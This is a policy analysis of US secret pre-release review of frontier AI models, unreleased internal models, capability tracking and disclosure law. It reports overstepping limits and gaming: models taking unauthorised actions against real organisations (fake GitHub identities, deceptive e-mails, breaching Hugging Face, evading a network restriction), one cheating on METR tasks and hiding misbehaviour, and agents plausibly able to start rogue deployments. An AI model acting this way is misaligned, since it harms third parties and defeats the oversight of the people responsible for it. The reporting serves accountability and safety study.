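The public could not see what government officials tested, whether they found anything, or whether OpenAI changed the models as a result. Agencies had until 1 August to write the framework for such reviews and had not yet done so. A week earlier, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

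OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But the Commerce Department had just given a competitor, Anthropic, ninety minutes to cut off its users, and a company in OpenAI's position would have considered that. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case affects companies' compliance with the order.

The 13-day interval may also reflect a timetable shared across companies. Google's restricted previews of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon in the autumn also lasted 13 days, and Google gave the government's voluntary process as one reason for Argon's gradual release. Three equal intervals at two companies are stronger evidence of a shared timetable than Google's two alone. But the order doesn't mention a 13-day period, and officials have not announced any agreement with developers on one.

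### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the final version with invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

What the public knows about the contents comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the following terms:

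- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access.
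- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. The results are then more likely to apply to the version customers get, but developers have little time to fix a serious fault before launch.

The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for the models the framework leaves out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exclusion covers the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach those developers anyway. The exclusion matters more for American companies that publish weights, and some of them did not know whether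 they could submit a model.

It was also unclear whose employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict a company's internal use of its most capable model for up to a month, which few other proposals do.

### Attempts to get it published

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House framework for testing AI models on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued the agencies on 1 September, according to its account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

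The agencies replied on 30 October. They had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which drew on the letter and its index. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. As of early November, the framework had not been published.

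The government cited three exemptions in the Act to withhold the seven pages. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers certain privileged communications within and between agencies. The use of Exemption 1 seems to conflict with what a White House official told Axios in August when asked about the secrecy, which was that the administration would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only part of the document may be classified. If only part is classified, the agencies would normally release the rest, but they said that no part could be separated out. Exemption 5 mostly protects advice and drafts, and seems a poor fit for a finished policy that officials had already gone over with private companies.

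The request also covered which organisations are trusted partners and what legal authority the government relies on. Neither answer would contain test material, but the agencies released nothing on either question.

### The request about British testing

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release, and had then reversed that decision. Reuters summarised the report in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, carried by the Business Times. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the Telegraph is the only source for this account.

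Reuters' summary omits the date of the original request and the reason for it. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether any models missed British testing before launch, or which ones. If a test was shortened or cancelled, the only public sign might be a missing paragraph in a system card, which readers could assume was the developer's choice.

The administration may have wanted to keep models with strong hacking abilities in American hands until its own agencies had examined them. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Such a request would still have a downside for safety. If the British institute, which publishes some of its findings, cannot test a model, the public has to rely more on the developer and on American agencies, which have published little about their reviews.

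The reversal lets developers give the institute early access again but does not require them to. The administration could also repeat the informal request it withdrew, so continued access depends on its goodwill.

### The case for confidential review

Some parts of a review must be secret for it to work. If developers know the questions in a hacking test, they can train a model to pass or fail it. Published questions can also end up in training data by accident, which is why OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a private test as well. The NSA's benchmark may also draw on attack methods unknown to other countries, which publication would reveal.

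The findings can be as sensitive as the tests. If a model found a way into a water company's control systems during the review, a public report would show attackers where to look before anyone had repaired the fault. Confidentiality also encourages developers to be open with the reviewers. The order requires protections for intellectual property, and a company is more likely to explain how it built a model or hand over embarrassing test results if its competitors will not see this information.

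Federal agencies that write binding rules normally publish a draft, invite comments and answer them, which takes many months. The order allowed 60 days. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within a year, so a slow and open process might have produced its first review after the most useful period for defenders had passed.

These are good reasons to keep test questions, unrepaired flaws and trade secrets out of public view, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the process. Knowing how long a review lasts, which officials take part or how a developer can object would not help anyone attack a water company. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that the White House had defended secrecy for aspects of the evaluation, a claim too narrow to justify withholding the entire framework.

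The UK institute has shown that a government tester can publish alarming results. It reported that during cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive e-mails. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, and it admitted that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. It disclosed a weakness in the models and another in its own controls without giving readers instructions for an attack.

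### The case against it

In a letter of 9 September, more than two dozen American organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, structure and requirements. The two sides therefore agree on more than the lawsuit suggests, and their main dispute is over whether to publish the rules.

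When officials give no public reasons for a decision, outsiders cannot check whether they treat companies alike. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration, and TechRadar mentions an attempt by Trump to blacklist the company. The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have been a sound response to a real danger, an overreaction or a way to pressure a company the president disliked. A published standard, applied to every developer, would help people tell which it was and would protect officials who had acted properly.

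Developers have few ways to object. The executive order gives them no right of appeal, and they may not be able to see the threshold the NSA applied. A company could still sue under other laws, but its model might be out of date by the time a judge ruled.

Having the NSA review models also creates a conflict of interest. The NSA's work includes spying on foreign computer networks, so it has a use for models that are good at breaking into them. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The agency therefore has an interest in obtaining powerful models early and some interest in keeping their capabilities quiet. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and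 questioned". A civilian agency would have less of a conflict, though it would still need the NSA's expertise.

Critics also see favouritism in the process. According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, three companies commented on the draft, and smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the later talks. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while others work without knowing what the framework says. Customers may start to prefer government-reviewed models, and companies that help choose the trusted partners can offer early access to organisations they want as customers.

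This objection is sound on access to information but weaker on the burden of the review. Most small companies do not have models powerful enough to be covered, and open models are exempt. Nolan noted that developers trying to catch up may benefit, because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders. The lack of information does more harm to the review itself. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. If the government wants wide participation in a voluntary scheme, it has an obvious reason to publish the terms.

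The scheme may work like a permit system in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray titled its analysis *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order: A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that developers face no penalty for staying out, but may be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. After June, developers also had to consider export controls.

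The evidence for Thierer's description is incomplete. A licensing body can refuse an application, but agencies have not publicly blocked any model under the framework. If they had privately persuaded a developer to delay one, the public might never know. An ordinary licence also comes with written criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal. If developers feel unable to say no to the agencies, they have the burden of a licence without those protections, and the public has no decision to examine.

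The government could meet many of these objections without releasing any test questions. It could publish the seven pages with any sensitive lines removed. After each launch, it could state when the review began and ended, which agencies took part and whether they had asked for changes. It could give the findings to congressional committees in confidence.

### Changes since October

The administration has since added new bodies and promises, but these mostly do not concern review before release. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI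 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), so its report should appear in the first half of February 2027.

By mid-October the task force had told developers to report security incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The wording is firmer than the June order's, but incident reports reach the government after something has gone wrong. The task force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, according to the law firm Baker Botts (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). One of the task force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into several leading developers. On 5 November the Justice Department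 announced a separate task force to protect American AI from misuse by foreign actors and fraudsters (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the six signatory companies had agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but these milestones do not require anyone to publish what the auditors or the government's reviewers find. The Accord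 also has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Congress may be more effective than the lawsuit in making the framework public. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Novak expects them to start investigations when they take their seats in January. The exemptions the agencies used against Protect Democracy apply to requests from the public, not to demands from Congress, though an administration can resist congressional demands on other grounds.

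## Unreleased models and the outside view of the frontier

A company's staff may use a model every day even if the company never intends to release it. Outside testers then have no launch date to work towards, and officials have no date from which to count the 30 days in the June executive order.

Holding a model back keeps it away from people who would misuse it, but it also leaves outsiders guessing about what the company has and how it uses it. The protection comes from restricting access, so the company can disclose much of this information and still prevent misuse. Anthropic, for example, did not give the public access to Claude Mythos Preview but published its test results. Hiding a model's existence as well might make thieves less likely to look for it, but it does little else to prevent misuse.

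Nor does holding a model back prevent accidents during internal use or testing, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Why internal use matters

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most capable systems to appear first inside AI companies. They argue that these systems could be more dangerous there than the versions customers later receive.

Internal versions of a model may have weaker safeguards. Researchers routinely work with helpful-only models, and safeguards can make a model less capable, so staff have a motive to do without them. A company that sells a harmful product risks losing customers and damaging its reputation, but this pressure is weaker for a tool that only employees use.

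Internal models may also have wider permissions. An agent might read the company's confidential code, run experiments on its computing clusters and change the software that trains the next model. Engineers normally review such changes, but Stix and colleagues warn that models could soon write code faster than people can check it. A fault or hidden goal in one model could then pass into its successor and eventually into models that the public uses.

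They also worry about how much power a company could gain. One that could replace hundreds of researchers with the AI equivalent of tens of millions might move far ahead of its competitors before any government noticed.

Much of this was speculative in 2025, as they acknowledged, because companies published very little about internal use. Better evidence came in May 2026 with METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined internal models at four companies. METR concluded that in February and March the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly resistant to the companies' security measures, but it expected that to change substantially within months.

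Companies may also test a model only briefly before their staff start using it. Anthropic spent 24 hours stress-testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before it gave the model to staff widely, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

### Will companies keep their best models?

Companies have kept leading models to themselves before. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Those delays were temporary, but Stix and colleagues think companies may increasingly keep some models permanently, because a model that can do AI research might earn more by speeding up its developer's work than by answering customers' questions. Selling it would also help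 competitors.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 whether companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers, some because they expected companies to differ. The paper also reports that 17 of 25 made a looser prediction, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves.

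Participants in 12 interviews gave competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy, and those in ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. A company has to divide its computers between customers and its own research, and one participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. But ten people mentioned financial pressure to release models. A start-up founder said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want revenue to grow.

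The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages, which describe a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

So far, companies have released some models and kept others for internal use. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and uses an unreleased model for its own research. One participant expected companies to go further and train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of a large model that they never sell. Customers would then be using a weaker model than the company's best, and might think it was the best.

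### Where trackers get their numbers

Outsiders follow AI progress mainly through benchmark scores and independent tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Its data table includes each model's version, release date and accessibility. METR tests models on its own set of software tasks and estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

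Anyone tracking AI progress can buy access to a model that is on sale, or collect scores from people who already have it. If the developer restricts access, they need an invitation or have to use the developer's figures. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but researchers without access could not repeat the test.

Developers' figures may also be on a different scale from public ones. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index for internal use. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it changed the card's wording to distinguish this version from Epoch's public leaderboard.

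Names cause other problems. A tracker that tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 separately could record two different cybersecurity scores for one set of weights. Results for two different models could also appear under one name after Google redirected the name of its March 2025 Gemini preview.

A model that is never released doesn't appear on charts that plot progress by release date. Leaving out unreleased models can also distort comparisons between groups of developers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged leading closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but open-weight models would be further behind any better models that companies keep for internal use.

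### How much progress a delay can hide

Epoch's recent estimates put progress at the frontier at 14 to 15 index points a year. If a company finishes a model and waits three months before releasing it, the public sees nothing of about a quarter of a year's progress:

14.5 × 3 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.6 points

Task length grows by multiplication, so the calculation is different. The UK institute and Anthropic have both estimated that time horizons double about every four months. Three months is three-quarters of a doubling period, which gives:

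2^(3 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.7

If the best public model can handle tasks that take a person ten hours, the unreleased one could handle tasks of about 17 hours.

| Delay | Hidden index points | Hidden growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 3.6 | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 7.3 | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 14.5 | 8 times |

These illustrative figures assume steady progress and an unreleased model exactly on the trend, but in practice progress comes in jumps. Epoch found that the four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to an average gap of 8 points, whereas the steady rate would give about 5. At the faster pace implied by that gap, a three-month delay would hide 6 points.

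Changes in the delay can also mislead people who study the trend. If every developer always waited three months, the line on the chart would shift by three months but keep the same slope. If the usual delay instead grew from one month to four over a year, the models released that year would show only nine months of progress, or about 11 points instead of 14.5. A reader of the chart would think AI progress had slowed by a quarter, when companies had only become slower to release their models.

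### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. On 26 June 2026, while OpenAI was still restricting GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, METR (2026) published its evaluation of the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. Although OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw chain of thought, METR could not say how long a task the model could complete.

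The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
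|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

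The gap is so wide because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. A simple form of the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The result for a very capable model depends heavily on the longest tasks, and only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

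Suppose, to simplify, that the estimate depended only on five 16-hour tasks and that b were 1. A model that completed two of them would have a time horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completed four would have a time horizon of 64 hours. Changing the verdict on two tasks would therefore multiply the estimate by six. METR's real calculation is steadier because it uses all the tasks, but the long ones still have the most influence on where the curve crosses one half.

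None of the three methods is fully satisfactory. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

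It nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable for a single model, but relying on the trend is somewhat circular, because trackers measure models to find out whether the trend is holding. If they use the trend to replace failed measurements, they are likely to miss a sudden jump.

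METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, and had told METR about incidents during internal use. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. A better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. METR wrote that nobody could settle this with a traditional test before release, since it would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

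OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said the teams had an informal understanding with it to check only for confidential material, and that it had not changed its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

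### Four glimpses inside the companies

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several disclosures about unreleased models and internal testing. Outsiders can check some of these more fully than others.

| Subject | Disclosed | What the company published | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August | Comparisons with other models, main uses and risk ratings | Very little without Anthropic's permission |
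| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The decision not to release it, with a short explanation | That customers did not receive it |
| OpenAI's mathematics papers | 6 October | 722 manuscripts | Whether the proofs are correct |
| Incidents in internal testing | July to September | Accounts of what happened | Whatever left traces outside the company |

#### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its 186-page risk report for August, where it described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. Its staff use Model 2 heavily to write code, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that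 Model 2 is one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and tests but doesn't intend to release.

The size of the hidden lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calculated that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. On a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the older Mythos Preview. A general index could therefore miss the improvements that matter most for internal use. But Mythos Preview also outscored its successor, Mythos 5, on this measure, so part of the difference may be noise.

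Mowshowitz suspected that, for internal purposes, Model 2 was several releases ahead of what the public had. His evidence was weak. Anthropic had mentioned the very large step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview only to say that Model 2's improvement was not that large, so the improvement could still have been small.

Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, the level at which it would start to worry about models improving themselves. It was less confident in this judgment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. It also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

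An ordinary reader cannot test any of these claims, and even a specialist needs material that only Anthropic has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, uses unpublished results of the company's monitoring for signs of faster research and details of a staff survey. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote. METR later reviewed two parts of that report.

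The report was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because it covered the period to 15 July, 30 days before publication. Still, Anthropic disclosed a model it could easily have kept secret, and later models will provide a rough check on its description. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model soon after calling its best internal one a modest improvement, people will have reason to ask what happened in between.

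#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between models that are too cautious, which give up when they meet an obstacle, and models that are too persistent, which may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models.

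The explanation is plausible, and it is more believable than a favourable claim about a model on sale because OpenAI gave up a product launch. But Jain's statement included no score or threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard was or how far the model fell short of it. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a competitor had just launched something better.

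OpenAI later offered GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely exploited loopholes in Gray Swan's public tests. But without a score for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell how much OpenAI had to improve.

The decision also leaves unclear what happened to GPT-6.1 inside the company. A model that exceeds its authorisation endangers any organisation that uses it, including its developer, which might give it access to far more sensitive systems than a customer would.

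#### Mathematics from an unreleased model

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

These papers are the easiest of the four disclosures to verify, because a proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. Anyone with the right software can run the Lean files. A mathematician then has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass the software's check. For results without Lean proofs, experts have to check the argument by reading it.

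Correct proofs establish a minimum for what the model can do, which outsiders can confirm without access to the model. But outsiders can't work out its success rate, because they don't know how many problems it attempted, how much computing it used or how much people helped. The 722 papers could come from 1,000 attempts or a million. Mathematical ability is also weak evidence of whether the model stays within its instructions or would help with a cyberattack.

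#### Late reports of incidents

Companies have also revealed internal activity when something went wrong. The dates show how long outsiders waited.

| Event, in general terms | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Anthropic's safety filters did not run on contractors' conversations | May 2025 to April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
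| OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 16 July (by Hugging Face); 26 August (OpenAI's technical report) |
| OpenAI's models accessed public information on US government websites | Summer 2026 | Late September 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent evaded a network restriction during training | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the dates of the contractors' conversations. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic breaches in July, and Press Trust of India reported the September incident at OpenAI.

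Part of each delay may be the time a company takes to notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found its three breaches only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's incident. A long gap therefore does not prove that a company was hiding something, and a rule requiring immediate reporting would not have helped until the companies knew about the incidents.

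The affected organisations can check a developer's account against their own records, but other people mostly have to accept it. In a letter of 10 August, the office of Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for more information about its three breaches and noted that the company had not released the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had still not released the logs or said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

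The total number of times models exceeded their limits would be more informative than another detailed account of one incident. Three breaches in a year mean something different if they are the only ones than if they are the worst of several hundred. SiliconANGLE reported that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the three, so outsiders could not look for the same behaviour by testing a public version.

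### What companies could publish about internal models

Companies currently choose what to reveal about internal models, apart from some reporting duties in newer laws. Charnock and colleagues propose a common list of what to disclose. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining important infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Claude Mythos 5 would therefore count even though Anthropic also offers it to vetted customers. Stix and colleagues' definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a developer could release a model and no longer have to explain how its own staff use it.

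The proposal has four categories.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on research benchmarks; share of computing power | Outsiders can notice a sudden jump and judge the pace of progress | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of training changes that experts review | Outsiders can estimate how far an accident might spread | Competitors learn valuable methods; the company may face criticism |
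| Safeguards | Monitoring, limits on what models can do, and attempts to defeat both | Experts can find weaknesses and suggest repairs | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report and handle problems | Outsiders can judge whether the company has proper control | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to publish |

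Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce most of these dangers by publishing a summary and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For instance, a company could tell the public that it monitors its agents without explaining how to avoid the monitor. It could immediately tell an auditor which public model an internal model is related to, and publish that information after a short delay.

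Disclosing how computing power is used is harder. A sharp rise in the share that a company devotes to internal models would be a useful warning that it is automating its research, but competitors would see it too and might rush to catch up. Charnock and colleagues suggest rounded or normalised figures, and confidential reports when even those would reveal too much. Confidential reports would keep regulators informed, but trackers and the public still could not see the hidden lead described earlier.

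Confidentiality can only partly protect a company from embarrassment. A company may be reluctant to admit that its agents work for days without supervision, and a regulator could object even if the public never finds out. Companies with poor practices could also defend themselves by pointing to a competitor whose published practices are worse. Some of these disadvantages to the company are necessary for accountability.

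For companies unwilling to publish everything, the paper recommends starting with four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how far internal models differ from public ones in important abilities;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is especially useful because outsiders could follow it over time. If the share fell from 90 to 40 per cent in a year, they would know that people were losing direct control of the work, even if they knew nothing else about the model. The question about methods is also necessary because the percentage alone could mislead. It doesn't show whether an expert studied a change for an hour or approved it after a glance.

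Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses internal models. They prefer this to a section in each system card, because a company can use a model for months without releasing anything. A fixed timetable is also easier to enforce than one that depends on the company's view of what is significant.

Even with quarterly reports, the information would be 120 days old by the time the next report came out if a company took 30 days to prepare each one, as Anthropic did in August. By then, at the rate of progress assumed earlier, the length of task that the best models can handle would have doubled.

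The scheme's main weakness, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders may be unable to verify the reports. They argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement can be used against them later. That deterrent works only if the truth is likely to come out. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion into its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had given a false figure for how much human review its training code gets.

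Evaluators with access to internal systems could check such figures. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a partial example. The four participating companies could not veto its publication, but they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve good relations with the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then left.

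## What counts as release in law

Companies mostly choose what to reveal about models they keep in-house, but they have some legal duties. Many of these begin only when a company "deploys" a model (the term in California and New York) or "places it on the market" (the term in the European Union). Whether a company must report a restricted preview, an anonymous launch or an internal model therefore depends largely on how lawmakers have defined these terms.

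### California: "deploy"

California's governor signed *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), the state's main law on advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. The law defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

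The definition sets no minimum number of users and has no exception for models labelled as previews. A company has deployed a model if it lets even one customer use it for that customer's own work, but not if it only gives outside testers such as METR access to evaluate it. This is sensible, since otherwise the company would have to publish its safety report before the testers had finished.

The law covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, for example, would depend on how much computing went into it, not on whether OpenAI had stronger models. But developers rarely publish that number, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the law applies to a model.

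Before deploying a new frontier model, or at the same time, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and the results;
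- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else they did to follow their own published safety framework.

A system card counts as the report if it contains this information. A 22-day delay like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now be a breach if the model was above the computing threshold.

The duty has limits even when a developer meets it on time. A company may publish its report at launch, so outsiders have no chance to read it beforehand. It must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law sets no minimum testing period like the 20 business days in the European code. The risk summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be hard to fit into that definition.

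The same reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Each large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. The law itself doesn't specify how big the change has to be.

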